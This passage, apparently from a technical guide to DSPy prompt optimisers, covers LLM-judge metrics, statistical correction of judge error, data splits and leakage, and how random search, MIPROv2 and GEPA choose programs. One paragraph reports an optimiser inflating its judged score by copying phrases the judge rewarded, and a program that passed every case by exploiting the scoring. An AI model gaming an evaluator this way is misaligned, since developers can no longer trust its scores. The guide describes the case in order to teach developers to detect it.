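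`SemanticF1` uses a model to estimate precision and recall, each between 0 and 1. Precision is the share of the program's response that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference that the response covers. The function combines them with the same formula as token F1 but doesn't count words.

`CompleteAndGrounded` is for programs that search before they answer. It makes two model calls, one to estimate completeness (how much of the reference the response covers) and one to estimate groundedness (how fully the retrieved passages support the response). The function again returns the F1 of the two. Groundedness doesn't measure whether the passages are true, so a program that retrieves an outdated page and repeats it faithfully gets full marks for groundedness.

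Both functions return the F1 score during evaluation and a pass or fail during tuning, with a default threshold of 0.66. According to DSPy's source code, they return a pass or fail only when the caller supplies a trace, the record of the program's intermediate steps. `Evaluate` doesn't supply one, so an optimiser that scores its candidates through `Evaluate` gets the continuous score. The threshold applies when the optimiser calls the metric with a trace, for example to decide whether a run is good enough to become a demonstration.

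The default threshold is fairly lenient. If precision is 1, a recall of 0.5 gives an F1 of 0.667, which passes. A response that covers half of the reference without errors can therefore become a demonstration, which may teach the model to leave things out. At a threshold of 0.9, a response with a precision of 1 would need a recall of about 0.82.

Pass rate and average F1 can rank programs differently. Suppose every answer from program A has an F1 of 0.67, while 60% of program B's answers score 1 and the rest score 0.6. If the pass threshold is between 0.6 and 0.67, A passes on every example and B on 60%, but the average F1 is 0.67 for A and 0.84 for B.

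Language-model judges agree with people quite well on short factual answers. Badshah and Sajjad had two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, grade each answer against the reference, and used GPT-3.5 only when the two disagreed. The method, also known as CLEV, reached a kappa of 0.91 to 0.99 with the majority verdict of the human graders on three of the datasets. On TriviaQA, where almost all answers fell into one class, kappa was between 0.68 and 0.85. Kappa can be low on such data even when raw agreement is high. When the first two models make the same mistake, the method doesn't call GPT-3.5, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

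These are old models, but the errors that Badshah and Sajjad found are worth checking for in any judge:

- Judges sometimes overrated long, fluent answers and undervalued short correct ones.
- Some judges ignored the reference. Asked when the New England Patriots last played the Miami Dolphins, a model gave a date in January 2023. The reference said November 2024, but the judge accepted the answer and claimed that it matched.
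- Others held so closely to the reference that they rejected valid rewordings.

Models may also rate their own outputs more highly than those of other models. A DSPy judge is a module and runs on the model the developer has configured, so by default the same model generates and grades the outputs. Assigning the judge a different model avoids this.

Agreement can be much lower when the judge has to apply a rubric. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, spent six rounds adjusting a judge of code quality against expert labels for 54 repositories. Several rewrites of the rubric didn't improve agreement. Agreement improved when the judge had to write its rationale before its score, but it was still only about 52% after the last round. DSPy's built-in judges already prompt the model to reason before it gives a score.

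### Checking a metric against hand-graded outputs

A developer can test any of these metrics by grading a sample of outputs by hand and counting four kinds of case. Suppose people grade 200 outputs and find 120 right and 80 wrong:

| | People say right | People say wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Metric accepts | 102 | 4 |
| Metric rejects | 18 | 76 |

Sensitivity is the share of right answers that the metric accepts, here 102/120 or 0.85. Specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 76/80 or 0.95. The overall agreement of 89% is less useful because it doesn't show that the metric mostly errs by being too strict. For a metric with a continuous score, such as `SemanticF1`, the developer has to choose a threshold before filling in the table.

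The graded outputs should be a random sample of what the program produces. Difficult cases are the most informative about how a metric fails, but a sample chosen for difficulty gives the wrong error rates. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) found that the same automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.67 on a sample weighted towards hard cases and 0.92 on a balanced one.

Human graders also disagree with each other, which limits how well they can check a metric. In the data Bulian and colleagues collected, two randomly chosen ratings of the same answer agreed 92% of the time. If the metric disagrees with one grader on 8% of outputs, a second grader might do no better, so it helps to have two people grade part of the sample.

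### Correcting the observed rate

With these two numbers, a developer can estimate a program's true accuracy from the rate at which the metric accepts its outputs. The metric accepts some right answers and some wrong ones:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

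If the metric accepts 62% of 1,000 new outputs, the estimated share of correct outputs is (0.62 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.57/0.80, or about 71%. The formula comes from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the same derivation for LLM judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

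*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a metric overstates a program's accuracy when the true accuracy is below a threshold and understates it when the true accuracy is above. The threshold is (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates, (1 − specificity) and (1 − sensitivity). For the metric in the table it is 0.05/0.20, or 25%, so the metric understates the accuracy of any reasonable program. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a threshold of 75% and overstates the accuracy of every program below that.

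The corrected figure is less certain than it looks because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Write *o* for the observed rate, *t* for the corrected one, *Se* and *Sp* for sensitivity and specificity, *n* for the number of outputs that the metric scored, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ for the numbers of right and wrong answers in the hand-graded sample. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

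$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\dfrac{o(1-o)}{n} + t^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + (1-t)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

In the example the standard error is 3.6 points, so the true accuracy is probably between 64% and 78%. Scoring an unlimited number of outputs with the metric would reduce the standard error only to 3.0 points, because most of it comes from the hand-graded sample.

Grading 200 of the new outputs by hand and ignoring the metric would give a standard error of 3.2 points, so the correction does not improve the estimate here. Lee and colleagues found the same for seven recent judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on human preferences between chatbot answers. Human labels alone gave a less variable estimate than the same number of labels used to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough for the correction to help.

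The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, measures how informative the metric is. It is 1 for a perfect metric and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the correction becomes erratic as the denominator approaches 0. The formula can also return impossible values. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it with a specificity of 91/94 and set the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%, where the formula gives a negative number.

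A metric that misses most faults can leave the true fault rate unknown. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge checking a transaction agent's conversations for faults recognised about a fifth of the fault patterns. If it also caught a fifth of individual faults and raised no false alarms, an observed fault rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 25%. An observed rate of 0% would give almost no information about the true rate.

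### When tuning changes the metric's errors

A developer could grade the seed program's outputs by hand once and use the results to correct every candidate's score, if the metric's sensitivity and specificity are the same for all the programs. But the correction is then unnecessary for choosing a program, because the metric shrinks every difference by the same factor. With the numbers above, a real gain of 10 points shows up as 8, and the better program still scores higher on average.

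But a new prompt can change the metric's error rates. Suppose the seed program and the tuned program are both right 60% of the time, but the tuned program's wrong answers are more persuasive, so the metric's specificity drops from 0.95 to 0.75. The seed scores 53% and the tuned program 61%. Correcting both scores with the seed's table gives 60% and 70%. The correction increases the false gain from 8 points to 10 because the formula divides the difference between the scores by 0.8.

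Crayton measured this effect with real prompts, asking six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist and using an automatic scorer to flag answers that made things up. Under one prompt the scorer wrongly flagged 1 of 38 responses that invented nothing, and under another it wrongly flagged 7 of 21. Those counts are small enough that chance could explain the gap. A larger comparison used the same 300 combinations of model and question under each prompt. The scorer's grades showed a 9.3-point rise in the rate of invented claims when a follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge instead of being neutral. A second language model's grades of the same responses showed a rise of 2.3 points, which is compatible with no effect. The study shows that how much two graders disagree can depend on the prompt, but it doesn't show which grader was right, because the reference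 grades came from a model and not from people.

The same failure can reverse a ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points, but both judges were much worse at grading its answers than Qwen's, and their raw scores put Gemma behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. Correcting both models' scores with one shared table put Gemma behind by 33 and 22 points, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

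In these two studies the change in the error rates was accidental. An optimiser makes such a change more likely, because a wrong answer that the metric accepts raises a candidate's score as much as a right one. Wahi describes an optimiser that raised a program's judged score from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by copying phrases that the judge rewarded. Nobody had told the optimiser that the judge was sensitive to keywords, and the scores alone didn't show that the improvement wasn't real. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites another result from the same work, in which a program that exploited the scoring passed all 47 contract-analysis cases, while a clean baseline passed 68.1%.

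A table made from the seed's outputs can't detect this, since the seed never produced those phrases. After tuning, the developer needs to grade again, using the winning program's outputs. A good way is to run the seed and the winner on the same 100 questions that the optimiser never used, shuffle the 200 outputs, hide which program wrote each one and grade them all. This gives a two-by-two table for each program and a direct comparison between them that needs no correction.

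Grading responses directly is usually better than correcting each program's score with its own small table of graded responses. Crayton tried both on another pair of prompts. Using 48 graded responses per prompt to correct the scorer gave a difference of 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Grading all 300 matched responses gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

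If the held-out set is too large to grade in full, the developer can grade a random sample and use the metric to adjust the result. Suppose people grade 100 of the winner's outputs and find 66% right, while the metric accepts 70% of those 100 but 67% of all 1,000. According to the metric, the sample was 3 points easier than the whole set, so the estimate becomes 63%. Fiedler tested PPI++, a refined version that gives the adjustment less weight when the metric is poor. It was the most reliable of the methods compared, but on the biology questions it still estimated Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

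If the winner's table shows that the metric now accepts many wrong answers, the developer can repair the metric and run the optimiser again. The developer then needs to grade the new winner by hand too, because the new search may have found another gap in the metric.

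## Dividing labelled examples into training, validation and test sets

Whether any unused questions remain for grading the winning program depends on how the developer divided the labelled examples before tuning and on how much of each part the optimiser and the developer have seen since.

### Who may see what

Many optimisers use a language model, the proposer, to write new instructions. The proposer, the step that picks the best candidate and the developer need different access to the examples:

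| | Training set | Validation set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | inputs, outputs, labels, feedback | nothing | nothing |
| Selection step | not needed | scores | nothing |
| Developer | everything | scores | one score, after tuning |

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes a GEPA run that kept the roles of the training and validation sets separate. The proposer read feedback on small batches of training examples and never saw the validation set's inputs or outputs. The validation scores only determined which candidates were kept.

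The proposer must not have access to the validation examples because their text carries far more information than a score. The selection step can use 50 right-or-wrong marks to tell whether one candidate did better than another. But if the proposer had the text of the 50 questions and their labels, it could write the answers into the prompt, which would raise the validation score without improving performance on other questions.

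Researchers sometimes use the same examples by accident both to score candidate programs and to give the proposer feedback. In the exploratory runs behind *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the proposer saw failures from the set that the loop used for scoring. Enlarging that set therefore changed both how accurately the loop scored each candidate and which failures the proposer could read. The researchers removed this overlap before their main study. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the feedback also came from the validation examples. Across 17 runs that changed the prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on those examples and by 5.2 points on test examples. Because the same examples were used for both purposes, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the proposer having read them.

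### When a test set stops being one

Suppose a developer scores a tuned program on 100 test examples and gets 71%. The developer reads the 29 failures, notices that several involve dates, adds an instruction about dates and scores the program again. The new score is 76%, but it is no longer a test score because the examples shaped the prompt. A developer who never reads the failures still uses the test set as a validation set by trying five versions on it and keeping the best, or by running a script that restarts the optimiser until the test score passes 75%.

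Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that the same bias appears without any model training, whenever people choose among alternatives and report the result on the same data. They mention questionnaire design as another case. They advise social scientists who label texts with language models to explore freely on a small part of the data, then freeze a list of candidate prompts and compare them on a larger part, and finally score only the winner on the rest. They advise against editing the prompts after seeing the comparison.

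Developers also act on the test result when they use it to decide whether to release a prompt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 paper on checking AI-written clinical notes, reports three attempts to tune prompts for an LLM judge. It eventually adopted a rule that the software saves a new prompt only if it beats the old one on held-out data. An earlier, looser rule had let through a prompt that produced 21.9% false alarms on new data. One such yes-or-no decision does little harm to the test set, but a developer who keeps tuning until a prompt passes is using the test set to select prompts.

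Examples that can no longer serve as a test set are still useful for training or validation, but the final score must then come from new examples. This happens often, because DSPy advises developers to reconsider the task, data, metric and program after the first few optimisation runs. Its guide assumes that they also have a development set, which contains separate examples to explore. If they read failures there, the test set can remain usable through several rounds of changes.

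### How to share out the examples

DSPy's suggested starting split for prompt optimisers is 20% of the examples for training and 80% for validation, often the reverse of the split used for deep neural networks. A network has millions or billions of weights, and each extra training example helps to fit them. A prompt has room for only a few examples. In DSPy's random search over demonstrations, each module's prompt holds at most 16 by default. But the optimiser needs many validation examples to compare many candidates, some of whose scores differ by only a few points.

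With 300 examples, DSPy's split gives 60 for training and 240 for validation. For a program that is right 70% of the time, one validation score then has a standard error of 3.0 points. Reversing the shares would raise the standard error to 5.9 points.

The split works less well with 30 examples, because it leaves six for training. A program that is right half the time would produce about three successful runs from those six, fewer than the four that DSPy's demonstration optimisers try to collect by default. For about 10 examples, DSPy's list of optimisers recommends `BootstrapFewShot`, which collects successful runs as demonstrations without comparing candidates. It recommends random search for 50 or more examples, and `MIPROv2`, which searches over instructions and demonstrations together, for 200 or more "to prevent overfitting".

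Other sources divide the data differently. Comet's *Define datasets*, part of the manual for Opik, a competing set of prompt optimisers, puts most of the data in the training set. GEPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* does the same, at least for larger collections. *BT-APE* (2026), a paper on tuning prompts that classify software requirements, divided its data almost evenly.

| Advice or study | Training | Validation | Test |
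|---|---|---|---|
| DSPy, prompt optimisers | 20% | 80% | separate |
| Comet | 70–80% | 20–30% | optional, separate |
| GEPA, over 200 examples | 80% | 20% | not included |
| GEPA, under 200 examples | 50% | 50% | not included |
| Fang and colleagues | 10–20% | 40–60% | 20–30% |
| *BT-APE* | 30% | 30% | 40% |

GEPA benefits from a large training set because its proposer writes rules after reading failures, and more training examples expose more kinds of failure. It also runs each promising candidate on the whole validation set, so a larger validation set leaves budget for fewer candidates. For this reason, DSPy's version of GEPA logs a suggestion to consider a smaller validation set when there are more than 35 examples. According to GEPA's guide, however, a validation gain should also indicate a gain on the real task. With 35 examples, the standard error at 70% accuracy is 7.7 points, so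 only large validation gains can do this.

Neither the DSPy guide nor the GEPA guide cites an experiment that compares splits, so the percentages are starting points. It seems reasonable to give training a small share if the optimiser only draws demonstrations from it, and a larger share if a proposer learns from failures on it.

### What DSPy does when nobody passes a validation set

DSPy's optimisers accept a training set alone, and they handle the missing validation set in different ways.

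| Optimiser | What it takes from the training set | Where it scores candidates without a validation set |
|---|---|---|
| `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` | demonstrations | the whole training set |
| `MIPROv2` | demonstrations and material for instructions | 80% of the training set |
| `GEPA` | failures for the proposer to read | the whole training set |

If a developer provides no validation set, DSPy's `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` scores candidate programs on the training set. Its developers marked that line of the source code "TODO: FIXME: Note this choice." By default the optimiser scores 19 candidates: the program without demonstrations, two other fixed versions and 16 random ones. Suppose the training set has 50 examples and one candidate's prompt includes 16 of them, with their answers, as demonstrations. If the model copies those answers and gets 60% of the other 34 questions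 right, the candidate scores 73%. The program without demonstrations scores 60%. Both would get 60% on new questions, but the one with demonstrations scores 13 points higher in the optimiser's comparison. With only 20 training examples, the same candidate would score 92%.

DSPy protects against copying while it collects demonstrations by removing each example from the prompt before running the program on it, as DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family* explains. The code that later scores the finished candidates leaves their demonstrations in place.

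The 80% figure for `MIPROv2` comes from DSPy's *MIPROv2 Optimizer*, an older manual page marked as outdated. It says that 80% of the training set "will also be used as a validation set", so it is unclear whether those examples can still become demonstrations. In the current reference, a helper function divides the examples, but no percentage is given. The older page also limits the validation set to 100 examples for a light run, so someone who supplies 1,000 may get scores based on only 100 of them.

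`GEPA` at least logs a warning that reusing the training set for validation makes prompts overfit to it, and that developers who want prompts that work on unseen tasks should supply separate sets. Reuse is legitimate when only the training tasks matter, as with a fixed batch of problems that need the best possible answers. Otherwise, the risk of overfitting is greatest early in a run. According to GEPA's guide, early prompts sometimes include specific content from training examples, which later prompts turn into general rules.

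With all three, it is safest to pass both sets explicitly and check that they share no examples. DSPy's *Optimizers* says that demonstrations chosen from 50 training examples describe those 50, while rewritten instructions tend to transfer better. It recommends tuning instructions when the evaluation set is small or skewed.

### How information leaks between sets

Two sets can share information even if no example appears in both, often because the dataset contains duplicates. A dataset may list "What is the capital of France?" and "What's France's capital city?" under different ID numbers, so one could end up in the training set and the other in the test set despite a check by ID. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* kept its 600 held-out examples apart by ID and also checked for overlapping text in the TREC questions. Comparing texts after running them through the normaliser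 finds exact repeats, but finding rewordings takes a similarity search and some reading.

Examples can also share a source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, each labelled item was a pair of notes, and several pairs could come from one medical consultation and share its transcript and list of facts. If a random split had put one of these pairs in training and another in validation, the proposer could have learned facts about the patient that helped on the validation pair. The paper's remedy is to "split at the unit that shares structure", here the consultation. The developer shuffles the consultations and assigns each one, with all its pairs, to a single set.

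Two hundred pairs from 20 consultations are also closer to 20 independent examples than to 200, for the same reason that grouped questions enlarged the standard error on DROP. In the clinical-notes study, gains of five to seven points on 20 consultations did not appear on 47 others. One of those gains, of 5.2 points, came from eight wins and three losses, a split that chance alone would produce fairly often (p = 0.23).

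Whether having examples from the same source in different sets counts as leakage depends on who will use the program. If a support bot will mostly serve new customers, each customer's messages should all go into one set. If the same customers will keep coming back and the bot will have their old conversations as demonstrations, splitting each customer's messages across the sets gives a realistic estimate of its performance.

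Messages sent around the same time cause a similar problem. Suppose a service fails one afternoon and 40 customers ask about it. A random split would put some of these messages in each set, and a demonstration from the training set would contain most of the answer to those in the test set. The developer can instead sort the messages by date, train on the oldest, validate on the next and test on the newest. This also resembles real use, where the questions are written after the prompt. Scores may be lower if policies or products have changed, but users would experience the same drop.

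Splitting a sorted file in order can cause trouble unless the developer intends a split by date. The sample code in GEPA's guide assigns the first 80 examples to training and the rest to validation. If the file lists all the complaints before all the refund requests, the validation set may contain only refund requests. Shuffling first usually solves this, but a rare label can still be missing from a split. If nine of 300 examples have a certain label, a random 20% training set has about a 13% chance of containing none of them.

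Stratified splitting prevents this by dividing each label's examples separately. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025), a comparison of prompt optimisers on classification tasks, drew up to four training examples for each label. Equal numbers suit a training set, where the aim is to show the optimiser every label. A validation set should usually keep the labels in their natural proportions, since otherwise a prompt that improves a rare label at the expense of a common one may be selected.

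All the sets should resemble the data the program will be used on. *Automatic Prompt Optimization for Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) used DSPy to tune prompts that extract facts from text, scored by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1. On the SynthIE dataset, one prompt gained 0.08 when its training and validation examples also came from SynthIE. When the examples came from another dataset, REBEL, that prompt gained only 0.01 and a different prompt lost 0.04.

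Finally, information can leak through the developer. Someone who edits the seed program after reading validation failures is acting like a proposer that can see the validation set. To avoid this, the developer can read failures only from the training and development sets. To check for leaks through the optimiser, the developer can search the final prompt for runs of about eight words that also appear in the validation or test examples.

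### Cross-validation for small collections

With 60 labelled examples, a 20% test set has only 12, too few to give a reliable score. In five-fold cross-validation, the developer divides the examples into five parts, tunes on four, scores on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. The average score then covers all 60 examples.

If the developer compares many configurations this way and reports the winner's average, the figure is too high. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) makes the classic argument, which *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) summarises. Any criterion for choosing a model is computed from a finite sample, so it has variance as well as bias. A thorough search finds configurations that suit chance features of that sample, and these can do well on validation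 data but badly on new data. In Cawley and Talbot's experiments, a more flexible method with more settings to tune could score higher than a simpler one on validation data but lower on held-out data. A prompt with many tunable parts probably carries a similar risk.

Nested cross-validation puts one cross-validation loop inside another. The inner loop makes every choice using only the outer loop's training data, and the outer loop scores the result on examples that played no role in the choice. According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), the resulting score describes the whole selection procedure, not one particular model. The guide also warns that nesting can't repair an outer split that separates members of a group, so all examples from the same consultation or customer have to stay in one fold.

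*Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) takes the opposite position in its title. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because scores that are too high for every candidate can still rank the best one first. The developer then has a good program with an inflated score.

Fang and colleagues doubt that nesting helps as much with prompts, because a language model's weights stay fixed. They are right that if the model's output isn't random, a prompt produces the same answers whichever fold an example is in, so rerunning it adds nothing. Rotating the folds is still useful, though, and needs no extra model calls. Suppose a developer writes eight prompts without looking at the 60 examples and runs each prompt on all 60. For each fold, the developer picks the prompt with the best score on the other 48 examples and records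 its score on the 12 in the fold. The average of the five recorded scores is a fair estimate of the score achieved by picking the best of eight prompts.

An optimiser changes this, because the prompts it writes depend on the training examples it was given. Each fold then needs its own tuning run. For a program with two modules, DSPy's source code sets the budget of a light GEPA run at about 730 + 6*V* program runs, where *V* is the number of validation examples. With 100 labelled examples and half of the tuning data used for validation, the costs compare as follows:

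| | One split | Five outer folds |
|---|---|---|
| Examples available for tuning | 80 | 80 in each fold |
| Tuning runs | 1 | 5, plus 1 on all 100 examples for the final program |
| Program runs, including held-out scoring | 990 | 5,980 |
| Model calls, at two per program run | about 2,000 | about 12,000 |
| Held-out examples scored | 20 | 100 |
| Standard error at 70% accuracy | 10.2 points | about 4.6 points |

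Making six times as many calls cut the error by more than half. The figure of 4.6 is approximate because the five tuning runs share most of their examples, so their results are not independent.

A full inner loop costs much more. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) calculates the number of fits by multiplying the numbers of outer folds, inner folds and configurations. Comparing three optimiser settings with five folds in each loop therefore takes 75 tuning runs. DSPy estimates about $2 and ten minutes for a typical simple run, so 75 would take $150 and, run one after another, twelve and a half hours. *BT-APE* used a single split because it had 90 combinations of dataset, model and prompting strategy to run, and nesting would have multiplied the cost of each optimisation by the number of folds. For one program and a few dozen examples, five outer folds with an ordinary training and validation split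 inside each are usually affordable.

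## How optimisers use the examples to choose a program

Optimisers differ in how often they use the validation set and in whether its scores affect which candidates they make next. Random search over demonstrations can make all its candidates without using any validation scores. MIPROv2 and GEPA use the scores of early candidates to decide what to try later.

### Bootstrapping with random search

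DSPy's `BootstrapFewShotWithRandomSearch` changes only the demonstrations. According to DSPy's guide to this family of optimisers, it treats a program like the Wikipedia question-answerer as follows:

1. It copies the program to make a "teacher" and puts up to 16 labelled training examples in the teacher's prompts. The developer can use a stronger model as the teacher.
2. It runs the teacher on a training question, after removing that question from the teacher's prompts.
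3. It applies the metric to the final answer. If the answer passes, the optimiser saves the trace, which supplies a demonstration for the query module and another for the answer module.
4. It puts up to four of these demonstrations in each module's prompt and fills the remaining places, up to 16, with plain labelled examples.
5. It repeats this with the training set in a different order to make each of the 16 random candidates, and adds the three fixed ones.
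6. It scores every candidate on the whole validation set and returns the one with the highest score.

If two candidates tie, DSPy's source code keeps the one it scored first. It scores the program without demonstrations first, so a candidate with demonstrations must score higher to replace it. Scoring all 19 candidates on 50 validation examples takes 950 program runs. The `stop_at_score` option ends the search as soon as a candidate reaches a target score, which saves money but may return a program that reached the target by luck.

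The optimiser uses the metric to select the demonstrations as well as the winning program. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues write that if an output scores above a threshold, the optimiser treats the whole trace as correct. Suppose a training question asks for a town's average January temperature and the label is "-5". The model finds the right passage, loses the minus sign in its reasoning and answers "5". Exact match accepts this answer because DSPy's normaliser deletes the hyphen from the label. The faulty reasoning then goes into the prompt as a worked example. If the tuned program drops more minus signs as a result, the validation score won't fall, because the same metric is used there and accepts the same mistake.

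The harder the task, the more often this happens. Take the metric from the hand-grading example, which accepts 85% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones:

| Teacher's true accuracy | Accepted traces with a wrong answer | Chance of at least one among four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 9% |
| 30% | 12% | 40% |
| 10% | 35% | 82% |

Two settings can make it worse. The first, `metric_threshold`, is unset by default, in which case any non-zero score counts as a pass. If the metric returns token F1 as a fraction, an answer that scores 0.2 would become a demonstration. The second, `max_rounds`, is the number of attempts DSPy allows on each training example. It is 1 by default, and higher values help with difficult questions. But if the metric is a language-model judge that accepts a given bad answer one time in 20, three attempts raise the chance of accepting it to 14%. DSPy's guide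 warns that with an erratic metric, the demonstrations depend on the metric's noise as much as on the program's quality.

### MIPRO and MIPROv2

MIPRO, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues introduced in 2024, tunes instructions and demonstrations together. DSPy's current version, MIPROv2, first collects several sets of demonstrations from the training examples, much as random search does. A proposer then writes several instructions for each module, using a summary of the training set, a summary of the program's code, some of the demonstrations and a randomly chosen tip such as "be creative". In the 2024 version, a model wrote the data summary by going through the training set in batches and adding observations until it had nothing more to add. For HotPotQA, the summary described trivia-style questions on subjects such as music, film and history.

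With 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each of two modules, there are 18⁴, or 104,976, possible programs. To find a good one, MIPROv2 tries a small number of them and uses a statistical model, called a surrogate model, to predict a combination's score from the results so far. This model, a tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides past trials into better and worse ones and favours choices that are more common among the better ones.

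In each trial, DSPy's implementation scores one combination on a minibatch, a random draw of 35 validation examples. After every five trials, it takes the combination with the best minibatch average and scores it on the whole validation set. At the end, it returns the program with the best full score. With 50 trials and 240 validation examples, the optimiser does 1,750 runs on minibatches and 2,400 on full passes, scoring each validation example about 17 times.

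Minibatches reduce the computation the search needs, but a combination can reach a full pass partly because its 35 questions were easy. The full pass removes much of that luck, but not all of it, because the 35 questions belong to the validation set and count again in the full score. Small validation sets also produce many ties. In the MIPROv2 runs in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, six to nine candidates tied for the best score on 16 validation items, and MIPROv2 kept the first.

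Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested their optimisers on seven tasks with Llama 3 8B and averaged five runs of each method on each task. For the larger tasks they used 500 training examples, 500 development examples and up to 2,000 test examples. Their names for the splits differ slightly from the ones used here. The optimisers used the training set to collect demonstrations and to score candidates, and the researchers used the development set to improve the optimisers themselves. Each run had a budget equivalent to 20 to 50 passes over the training set.

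| Task | Set | Untuned | Random search | MIPRO | MIPRO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | training | 35.4 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 13.6 |
| | test | 36.1 | 45.8 | 46.4 | 10.3 |
| ScoNe | training | 57.0 | 74.9 | 74.6 | 17.6 |
| | test | 69.1 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 10.3 |
| HoVer | training | 30.2 | 42.0 | 44.7 | 14.5 |
| | test | 25.3 | 37.2 | 39.0 | 13.7 |

When the training and test sets differ in difficulty, gains over the untuned program are a fairer comparison than raw scores, although an easy set also leaves less room to improve. On ScoNe, a set of logic puzzles about negation, the test set was easier, and the untuned program scored 12.1 points higher on it than on the training set. MIPRO's programs scored only 4.8 points higher, so their gain over the untuned program was 7.3 points smaller on the test set. HoVer, a fact-checking task scored on whether the program retrieves the right articles,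 has a harder test set. MIPRO's score fell from 44.7 on the training set to 39.0 on the test set, but this is not good evidence of overfitting because the gain hardly changed.

On small tasks, a program with a higher training score can do worse on test examples. On Iris, where the model identifies flowers from their measurements, MIPRO scored higher than random search on the 75 training examples (98.4 to 95.2) but lower on the 75 test examples (88.6 to 94.1). The test difference is about four flowers.

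In this study, tuning demonstrations alone generally worked better than tuning instructions alone. The exception was a version of HotPotQA with arbitrary formatting rules, such as ending every date with "Peace!". The seed instruction already stated these rules, but the untuned program scored only 6% on the test set. Random search reached 10.4% and MIPRO reached 23.3%. A few demonstrations can't easily show every rule, so the wording of the instruction mattered more.

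### GEPA

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), by Agrawal and colleagues, writes only instructions, and it writes them throughout the search instead of all at the start. It first scores the seed program on every validation example, then repeats one cycle until the budget runs out.

GEPA picks an existing candidate as the parent and runs it on three training examples. The metric returns a score and written feedback for each. In HotPotQA, for example, the feedback lists the relevant articles that the program hasn't found yet. A proposer (the "reflection model" in GEPA's documentation) reads the current instruction, the traces and the feedback, and writes a new instruction for one module. GEPA runs this child program on the same three examples and discards it unless it scores higher than its parent. If the child passes, GEPA scores it on every validation example.

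The three-example check is a weak filter. If a parent and child are equally good and each gets any question right half the time, independently, the child will beat its parent about 34% of the time. The child also has an advantage because the proposer has just read the feedback on those three examples. The validation set is therefore the main way to separate real improvements from lucky ones.

GEPA keeps each candidate's score on each validation example, as well as its average. It considers a candidate worth developing further if no other candidate has a score at least as high on that candidate's best examples. The following table has a seed program and two children, with 1 for a right answer:

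| Validation example | Seed | Child B | Child C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| Examples where it is best or tied for best | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of being the next parent | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

All three candidates remain eligible because each scores higher than every other candidate on at least one example. GEPA picks the next parent at random, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which a candidate is best. Child C has the worst average, but GEPA still gives it a one-in-six chance of being picked because its instruction may contain advice that the others lack.

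Suppose GEPA draws C and the proposer writes a child, D, that gets examples 1, 3, 4 and 5 right. D matches or beats B and C on every example, so GEPA drops both. The seed stays because it gets example 2 right and D doesn't. GEPA then picks D as the next parent with probability 4/6 and the seed with probability 2/6. If the budget runs out here, GEPA returns D, which has the highest average at 80%.

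DSPy's *GEPA in depth* makes the same distinction between the per-example scores, which GEPA uses to explore, and the average, which it uses to choose the winner. Keeping a varied set of parents therefore doesn't protect the final choice from luck. A lucky answer can also keep a candidate among the parents, so if C got example 5 right by guessing, GEPA would still use part of its budget to rewrite C's instruction.

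DSPy's version also merges candidates by default. If two descendants of the same program have improved different modules, GEPA can combine the new query instruction from one with the new answer instruction from the other. It does this only if neither descendant scored below their common ancestor on the validation set.

### How the validation set steers a search without being read

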